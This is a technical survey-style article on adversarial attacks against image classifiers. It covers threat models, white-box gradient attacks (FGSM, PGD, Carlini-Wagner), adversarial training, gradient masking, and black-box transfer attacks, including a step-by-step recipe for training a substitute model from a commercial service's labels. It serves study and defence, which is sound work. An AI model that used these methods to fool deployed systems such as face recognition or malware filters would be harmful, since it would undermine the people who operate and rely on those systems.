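# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks, and why so much research assumes full access to the model

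## What the attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that causes the model to handle it wrongly. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and uses them to compute the change. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know these internals and works from the model's outputs, or without any contact with the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against simple spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's research groups independently found effective ways to generate such inputs for neural networks, and both methods needed white-box access. Most early studies also assumed this access, according to a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), although many deployed systems never reveal their model.

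### Classifiers and altered inputs

The usual target is a classifier, a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "stop sign". Most classifiers compute a confidence score for every class and return the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters θ, which are numbers that training adjusts to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y). The loss grows as the scores move away from the correct label y. An attacker keeps θ fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. The gradient therefore shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

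An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model mishandle it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who recalls coining the term, prefers a broad definition that doesn't require the change to be small or to succeed. If only successful inputs counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

Most experiments limit the perturbation δ that the attacker can add to the input x by requiring ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size allowed. Under the common L∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any one pixel, so every pixel may change by up to ε. The L0 norm instead counts how many pixels change. Typical L∞ budgets are 0.3 for handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for small colour photographs with values from 0 to 255.

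Suya and colleagues explain the limit on how much an attacker may change an image as a way for the attacker to avoid suspicion. Goodfellow instead says that researchers cannot afford to have people label every altered image, so they keep the changes small enough to assume that the correct label stays the same. He calls the resulting contest a toy game that is useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

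*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an early image example. Changing each pixel of a photograph by at most ε = 0.007 changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it. That amount corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and people cannot see it. The paper also reports an attack on a much simpler model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is no ink and 1 is full ink, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily.

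Researchers report such results as either an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal within a stated budget, or robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) adds the attacker's strategy for using that knowledge and those capabilities.

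The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker needs a particular label. Goodfellow's example of a targeted goal is an intruder trying to get past face recognition at the door of a secure building. The system has to misidentify the intruder as someone with permission to enter, so being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help.

NIST lists six kinds of attacker capability, including control over the training data and control over the source code. Adversarial examples require control over the inputs to the finished model, and the degree of that control varies. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) distinguish attackers who can set pixel values directly from those whose changes have to survive a camera and the processing behind it. In one experiment they describe, the attackers printed their perturbation on the frames of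 a pair of glasses.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" here describe what an attacker knows. They come from software testing, where a white-box tester designs tests from the source code and a black-box tester sees only the program's inputs and outputs. Cryptographers also apply the terms to attackers. A black-box attacker can only submit texts for encryption or decryption, while a white-box attacker has the whole implementation and can inspect it as it runs.

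### Five levels of access to the model

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph as 62% cat, 31% fox and 7% dog. An attacker with full access to the model's internals can recompute those scores and also compute the gradient. Anyone can get this access when developers publish the model, as with OpenPilot, an autonomous-driving system cited by Apruzzese and colleagues. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker may also recover the internals by reverse engineering a model that developers have compressed and shipped on a phone.

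At the next level down, the attacker can send inputs and read all the model's scores but cannot see inside it. This can be the case even when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. Suya and colleagues describe a model running in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that keeps the parameters encrypted. The machine's owner can query the model as often as they like.

Commercial image-labelling services more often return only the top few scores. Google's Cloud Vision service chooses among tens of thousands of labels, and an ordinary customer has little use for a score on each. An attacker who receives only the top score, such as "cat, 62%", can still use it, because a fall to 58% after a small change to the image means the change helped the attack. Both this level and the one above it count as score feedback.

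With label-only feedback, the attacker sees only the model's predicted label, so altered images of a cat keep returning "cat" until an alteration changes the prediction. A face-recognition check that returns only "match" or "no match" gives this kind of feedback.

At the lowest level, the attacker cannot query the target before the real attempt. A malware author, for example, may have no way to test files against a victim's filter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders have neither the gradients of network intrusion detectors nor a way to query them. Some systems give less feedback than a label but more than none. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when its ordinary users see only delayed or indirect effects and may not learn whether anything happened, or why.

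If the attacker can query the target, the number of queries also matters, because a query-based attack uses the target's outputs on earlier inputs to improve the next one. Rate limits, fees and the attacker's wish to avoid detection limit this number, which is called the query budget.

### What the attacker already holds

An attacker who cannot query the target may still have a similar model, called a substitute or surrogate model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on the substitute and then uses it on the target. How likely it is to succeed depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and therefore on what data and ready-made models the attacker can get.

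Suya and colleagues include this second axis in their taxonomy, which has four dimensions and is based on 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers.

| Dimension | Settings, from least to most knowledge |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final attempt | None; interactive |
| Feedback on each query | Label only; top few scores; all scores |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's training data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
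| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

An attacker can get feedback only by querying the model, so the first two dimensions combine to give four settings. The last two give six, which makes 24 threat models in all. Researchers have left many of them unexplored.

Overlap here refers to distributions, meaning the kind of data and the set of labels. An attacker with fresh images from the same source as the target's training set has complete overlap, even without any images from that set. The quality and quantity of an attacker's data can also vary independently. Someone attacking a face-recognition system might have photographs taken in the same setting as the training data but far too few of them, while someone attacking a medical classifier might have all of ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, which is the wrong kind of data.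 The line between "too little" and "enough" is loose. Suya and colleagues suggest that attackers could draw it by how close a substitute model comes to the target's accuracy.

Pretrained models complicate the taxonomy because an attacker who downloads a public classifier benefits from its training data without having collected any. The taxonomy therefore treats pretrained models as a sub-axis, which records the attacker's own data as zero and rates quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. In the most heavily studied transfer setting, from one public ImageNet model to another, that data overlaps completely with the target's training data, which helps the attacker a great deal even without access to the target. Suya and colleagues caution that comparable models may not exist in other domains, especially security-critical ones.

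### Why "black-box" means different things

A single word cannot specify an attacker when this many things vary. Goodfellow complained in 2018 that the literature used "black box" inconsistently. Under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks", he wrote that a paper ought to state whether the attacker knows the task, the learning algorithm and the architecture, whether the attacker can send test inputs, and if so, whether the model returns probabilities or only a class.

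Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues compared published definitions of the black-box attacker. In a paper by Co and colleagues, the attacker knows nothing about the target and has no substitute datasets. In another, whose lead author was the same Suya, the attacker has pretrained models for the same task. In a third, by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker does not know the target model, but that model was trained on the same dataset as the model in the white-box experiment. A success rate measured in the second or third setting is weak evidence of how well an attack would work in the first.

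"White-box" is also used inconsistently. NIST uses it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker with some information about the model or its training data, so a partial copy of the training set would be enough. Shan and colleagues, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, assume a white-box attacker who knows the model's parameters but not its training data. Hui and colleagues call nearly the same attacker grey-box.

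Grey-box access is best read as any partial knowledge between white-box and black-box, so each paper has to specify what its attacker knows. Surveys define the term differently. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), the grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have similar training data. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the attacker can know the model and its training data, and lacks only knowledge of the defence added to the model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses the term for transfer attacks, which Suya and colleagues class as black-box.

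The "box" can mean the model alone or the whole deployed system, which usually also includes preprocessing, filters and further rules. An attacker who knows every parameter of the model but nothing about the preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues propose replacing the box terms with "perfect", "limited" or "zero" knowledge, and naming the component each time. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Fabio Roli, had already defined perfect knowledge as knowing four things: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters.

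### Which attackers can be ranked

A list does not show which of two attackers knows more. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, use order theory, the mathematics of ranking, to determine when two attackers' knowledge can be compared. They represent each piece of knowledge as an oracle, a device that takes a query and returns information. Roughly, one oracle dominates another if an efficient algorithm can always work out the second oracle's answer to a query from the first's. Exact knowledge also dominates a shortlist, so an attacker who knows the architecture ranks above one who knows only that it is one of five candidates.

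The rule confirms most of the ranking of access levels. An attacker who has all the scores can find the label by picking the highest. But two models could give identical scores on every input except the cat photograph, which one scores at 62% and the other at 58%. Both return "cat", so no algorithm can recover the score from the label. By the same reasoning, access to the top few scores ranks between access to all the scores and access to only the label.

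Access to a model's parameters gives an attacker at least as much knowledge as access to its scores, because the attacker can run the model to get the scores. With a linear model, an attacker could also recover the parameters exactly from the scores by solving equations. With a non-linear model, infinitely many parameter settings may fit any finite set of scores. Attackers can still train a close copy from the scores, but treating the two kinds of access as equivalent would require exact recovery.

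Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw separate diagrams for knowledge of the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. Attackers with knowledge from different categories often cannot be ranked against each other. For example, an attacker who has the target model's training data cannot compute the model's confidence scores, because they also depend on the architecture, the training procedure and the random choices made during training. An attacker who can read the scores cannot, in general, reconstruct the training data from them. The order is therefore only partial. An attacker with both kinds of knowledge outranks either one, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum define a combined oracle for such cases.

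Fenaux and Kerschbaum break down the attackers in a widely used paper by Madry and colleagues. One white-box attacker uses the model's parameters and loss function. A black-box attacker works from an independently trained copy of the network and uses the training data and the original training procedure. The white-box attacker knows more about the model but less about how it was trained, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework does not rank one above the other.

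The order ranks attackers by how much they know, not by how well their attacks succeed. Suya and colleagues found that a label-only attack mostly did better than attacks that also used the top confidence score, which suggests that researchers have not yet made good use of that score. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published results on undefended ImageNet classifiers. The best transfer attack, which used the training data and training procedure but had no access to the target, raised the average error rate from about 25% on unaltered images to 93.5%. An attack that used only confidence scores reached 98.5%. The two attacks had different perturbation budgets and were tested on partly different models, so the five-point difference is weak evidence about which kind of knowledge helps an attacker more.

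## White-box attacks: computing the change from the gradient

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient for any input in two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to produce the scores and the loss. The backward pass, or backpropagation, applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input and finds how fast the loss changes with each input value. A single backward pass does this for all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image.

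Three attacks published between 2014 and 2017 use this computation in different ways, and researchers still test defences with them.

### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy's group found its adversarial images with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, which searched for the image closest to the original that the network would give a chosen label. The search was slow. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step:

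x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss changes linearly between x and x′, this step gives the highest possible loss under the L∞ limit. It requires one forward and one backward pass.

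The straight-line condition holds exactly for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a classifier has 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The gradient of the score with respect to each input is simply that input's weight. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions add up:

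3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

An attacker who doesn't know the gradient might choose the signs at random. Most of the contributions then cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The first shift is about 55 times the second, although both attackers changed every input by the same amount. The attacker who knew the gradient had only one advantage, which was knowing the correct sign for each of the 3,072 changes.

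The difference is large enough to determine whether the label changes. Classifiers usually compute a raw score, or logit, for each class and convert the logits to percentages with the softmax function. For the photograph scored at 62% cat and 31% fox, the cat logit is higher than the fox logit by ln(62/31), or about 0.69. If the linear score is this gap, reducing it by 0.96 changes the label from cat to fox, while a random change would rarely move it by more than 0.05.

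The advantage also grows with the size of the image, because it equals the square root of the number of input values. For a 299 by 299 colour image, which has 268,203 input values, it would be a factor of about 518.

Experiments on neural networks also show that random changes have little effect. With ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method caused one of Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten-digit networks to misclassify 89.4% of images. To test whether training on random noise would protect a network, they trained one on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of images under attack.

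Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later evidence is mixed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear formula within a small region of inputs and a different one in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the logit of the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true because a path can cross many regions with similar slopes. A single gradient step can then work well even though the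 network isn't linear around the image.

### Projected gradient descent

Where the loss curves, the gradient at the original image can be wrong a short distance away. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the single step into several smaller ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a version that starts from a random point within the budget, called projected gradient descent (PGD):

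xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here t counts the steps, xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed range if a step has taken it outside. Under the L∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel value. If a pixel's original value is 120 and the budget is 8, its value has to stay between 112 and 128. If the attack's random start sets the pixel to 125, a step of 2 takes it to 127 and the next would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128.

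Like the fast gradient sign method, PGD tries to maximize the loss within the budget. On the linear classifier above, both methods produce the same image. On a neural network, PGD usually raises the loss more, but each step requires one forward and one backward pass.

This kind of search can stop at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss although a higher loss exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments support this for the networks they tested but cannot rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

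### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Both methods above fix the size of the change and look for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed the label they wanted and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. For the L2 norm, which measures ordinary straight-line distance between two images, their attack solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1

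f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The perturbation is δ, the target class is t, and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit of any other class. If the attacker wants the cat photograph labelled "fox", f starts at 0.69 and reaches zero when the "fox" logit equals the highest other logit. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants the target class to have, and is zero in the basic attack.

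The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. If c is too low, the search barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too high, the search changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that worked. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w.

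They ran 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 forward and backward passes for one image and one target. Much of this was a precaution, because the search usually came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. One used cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which depends on the softmax percentages instead of the logits. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, it produced changes about a quarter larger than those from the best version. The average gradient of this loss was around one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large by the end.

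### Adversarial training

A defender can use the same attacks to train a more robust model. Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

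The inner maximisation is the attack. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current parameters, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. Each update changes the model, so the defender has to run the attack again on the next batch. Danskin's theorem shows that these updates reduce the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

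The attack runs at every training step, so the amount of computation it needs matters. Szegedy's group had already tried training on adversarial images, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. A full Carlini-Wagner search on each of 60,000 training digits would take 12 billion forward and backward passes for one round of training. A 10-step PGD attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

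The fast gradient sign method takes even less computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it for adversarial training in 2014. They weighted the ordinary and adversarial losses equally, and the error rate of their digit network under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the allowed perturbation was large, networks trained on single-step attacks resisted only those attacks and had no robustness against PGD.

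Training against PGD worked much better if the network was large enough. Small networks predicted the same class for every image. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, against seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

Researchers are still trying to get similar protection by training with attacks that need less computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.45%, 0.46 percentage points above the best earlier fast method. The only method in the comparison that scored higher used a multi-step attack and needed several times as much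 computation.

### When gradient attacks fail

A gradient attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. When a defence causes this by making the gradient useless, researchers call it gradient masking. Attackers can also cause the failure by choosing the wrong loss or stopping too early.

Some models include a step that is not differentiable, such as rounding. A small change to the input of a rounding step either has no effect or makes the output jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can keep the real step in the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation in the backward pass. MeanSparse, a defence that removes small variations inside the network, is listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. It had 75.28% robust accuracy under the leaderboard's standard attack and 73.10% once the attack used such an approximation.

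Another defence on the leaderboard, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which also makes the output change abruptly. Its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when researchers restarted the attacks, including one that searches at random without gradients. Text poses a related difficulty because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount such as 8/255.

Randomness can also make the gradient less useful to the attacker. If a model randomly resizes each image before classifying it, the attacker computes the gradient for one size and the model may then use another. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, but with 30 draws each step takes 30 times as much computation. According to RobustBench, random defences often only make gradient attacks harder, without making the model much more robust.

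A badly chosen loss made the defence known as defensive distillation look strong in 2016. The defence divided the logits by a large constant during training but not in normal use. The undivided logits were so large that softmax gave almost 100% to one class, and the gradient of the usual loss nearly vanished. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack and succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their later attack, which works on the logits directly, succeeded on every image.

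Too few steps can also make a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. For their digit network, the strongest attack used 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, or 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It reduced accuracy to 89.3%, while 40 steps from one start reduced it to 93.2%.

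Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with the single-step method. An attacker with that budget can turn every image uniformly grey, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. No classifier can correctly sort identical grey images into ten classes, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the attack.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows the same pattern for a recent CIFAR-10 defence called FTA2C. Its accuracy was 60.44% against the single-step attack, 52.70% against 20 steps of PGD and 51.07% against 100 steps. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, reduced it to 48.10%.

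Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which used part of AutoAttack in its experiments, reports that generating one adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes. To save computing time, the paper tested on only a quarter of the CIFAR images.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench ranks defences by their lowest known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack figure unless another attack has produced a lower one. The table gives that figure for each CIFAR model. RobustBench keeps a separate list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 models on the leaderboard.

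| Benchmark and budget (L∞) | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues (highest) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Highest-ranked defence | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Defence with the highest AutoAttack score | 78.80% | 62.12% |

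The ImageNet figure may be too high. It was measured on a version of MeanSparse using only AutoAttack, and on the CIFAR lists a better-suited attack lowered MeanSparse's scores by two to three points. The ImageNet list may also omit stronger models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a different, very large network beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points after adversarial training on a much bigger dataset.

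Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. In July 2026, Bunzel found that its newest model dated from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' model still ranks first on CIFAR-10. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard robustness to small perturbations as a toy problem, but call it "largely unsolved".

Defended models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Goodfellow suggested choosing between models by estimating what share of inputs will be adversarial. If all errors count equally, the best CIFAR-10 defence makes fewer errors than the undefended model in the table once attacks make up more than about 1.5% of inputs. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists is correct on 99.5% of unaltered images. If its accuracy also fell to zero under attack, the threshold would be about 7%.

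More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict from many smaller training runs that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

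In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people labelled only about 90% of attacked images correctly. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much, even within the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, that the original label no longer fitted. A model that saw these images exactly as people do would lose points on the benchmark for giving a reasonable answer.

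## Black-box attacks through a substitute model

A transfer attack has three steps. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack such as projected gradient descent on it, and sends the altered input to the target. Only the second step needs gradients, and the attacker has full access to the substitute used in that step.

### Training a substitute on the target's labels

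An attacker with a large labelled dataset can train a substitute without contacting the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do it with very little data, by using the target to label the training images. Their attacker sees only the predicted label for each input and works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit.
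2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record the labels it returns.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each existing image, add it to the set, and return to step 3.

The attacker computes each new image as

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓFₖ(x))

where k is the label the target gave x, Fₖ is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The new queries therefore explore directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly. Papernot and colleagues also tried picking new points with random noise, but those substitutes failed to learn.

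"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tests the substitute-model attack on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, trained on images the researchers supplied. They could not see the classifier's architecture or parameters. Starting from 150 digits, six rounds of training produced a substitute with 81.20% accuracy, against 94.97% for the target. The researchers then used the substitute to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, and the target misclassified 84.24% of them. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00% accuracy, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. The paper reports 6,400 queries, which is 100 doubled six times. The same formula gives 9,600 for the substitute that started from 150 digits.

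Papernot and colleagues repeated the test on digit classifiers trained by Amazon and Google. They used either a neural network or logistic regression (a simple linear model) as the substitute. The table gives the share of altered digits that each target misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
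| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, refined method | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

In the refined method, the attacker periodically reverses the sign of λ. After the first few rounds, the attacker also creates new images from only a random sample of the existing ones, so the set stops doubling. Over ten rounds, this sampling cuts the number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

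Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which helps explain why the logistic substitute did so well with 800 queries. However, the two models need not be the same kind. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples also transfer between models trained with different techniques, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

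These were easy targets. Handwritten digits are simple images, and people can see a change of 0.3. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers train the Google service in this test on their own data, whereas Google trained Cloud Vision on its own large collection. According to Suya and colleagues, this way of training substitutes fails on complex image-classification tasks. DisGUIDE, a later attack that generates its own queries, needs at least 4 million for models trained on CIFAR-10.

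A substitute can also reveal gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The fast gradient sign method fooled the classifier on 10.12% of images when it used the classifier's own gradients and on 38.54% when it used a substitute's. The substitute had learned similar decision boundaries without the training that made the target's gradients misleading. When they trained the target with ε = 0.3 instead, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.31% of images.

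### Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for how much a transfer attack raises the target's loss. If the loss is roughly linear near the image and the budget ε limits the L2 norm, the increase is

Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂ · cos φ

Here ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the target's loss, and φ is the angle between that gradient and the substitute's. In a white-box attack the angle is zero, so cos φ is 1. Therefore cos φ is the fraction of the white-box effect that the substitute-based attack achieves.

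Suppose the target is the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, and the substitute has weights of the same size, 90% of which match the target's in sign. The other 10% push the target's score the wrong way, so the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A sign-based attack computed on the substitute then shifts the target's score by 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.77, which is enough to close the gap of 0.69 between "cat" and "fox". With 75% agreement, the shift is only 0.48 and the label stays the same, but this is still about 28 times the typical shift from random signs.

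The formula also implies that a target with larger gradients is easier to attack, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits and Android malware, among other data. For the digits, they trained targets and substitutes on separate sets of 5,900 images. Substitutes whose gradients were closer to the target's produced better attacks. Simpler models tended to make better substitutes, because their loss varies less from one training set to another. Attacks that make the substitute confidently wrong transfer better than those that only just change its label. An attacker using the Carlini-Wagner attack can increase the substitute's confidence in the wrong label by raising κ.

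*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes the similarity between models to their training data. It defines a feature as any function of the image, such as how furry it looks, and calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy rewards a model for using any useful feature, including patterns that people don't notice. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so one perturbation can mislead both.

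To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a standard model gave it a randomly chosen label, then saved the image under that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled a cat, although people would still see a dog. A new model trained on these apparently mislabelled images classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

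The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples Nakkiran constructed that don't exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are related to robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look.

### Attacks that fit the substitute too closely

The attack that works best on the substitute may transfer badly to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Their usual substitute was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), projected gradient descent without the random start, misled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. It misled VGG-16, also convolutional,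 on 36.5%, and ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 7.5%.

The single-step method misled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but did better than I-FGSM on the other two models, misleading them on 54.6% and 11.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting. Its repeated steps exploit details of the substitute's loss that other models do not share.

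The substitute's architecture also affected transfer in Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments, although they call its effect limited. With ε = 0.4, 75.74% of attacks transferred when the substitute had the same architecture as the target. With other architectures, the rate ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%.

### Ways to raise the success rate

Suya and colleagues sort the main improvements by which part of the attack they change. One group steadies the gradient. MI-FGSM, for example, adds momentum to I-FGSM by keeping a running total of past gradients:

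gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓJ(xᵗ) / ‖∇ₓJ(xᵗ)‖₁

The attack then moves each pixel according to the sign of gᵗ⁺¹. The constant μ sets how much weight earlier steps keep, so a direction that appears in only one step has less influence. Other methods average the gradient over several nearby images.

Another group of methods varies the input. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and other methods shuffle blocks of the image or mix in a second picture. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, which makes it less dependent on one model.

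An attacker can also change the loss. Many attacks disturb the features in a network's middle layers instead of its final scores, because different models are more likely to share those features. BFA, one such attack, is designed to suppress features specific to the substitute and strengthen those that transfer.

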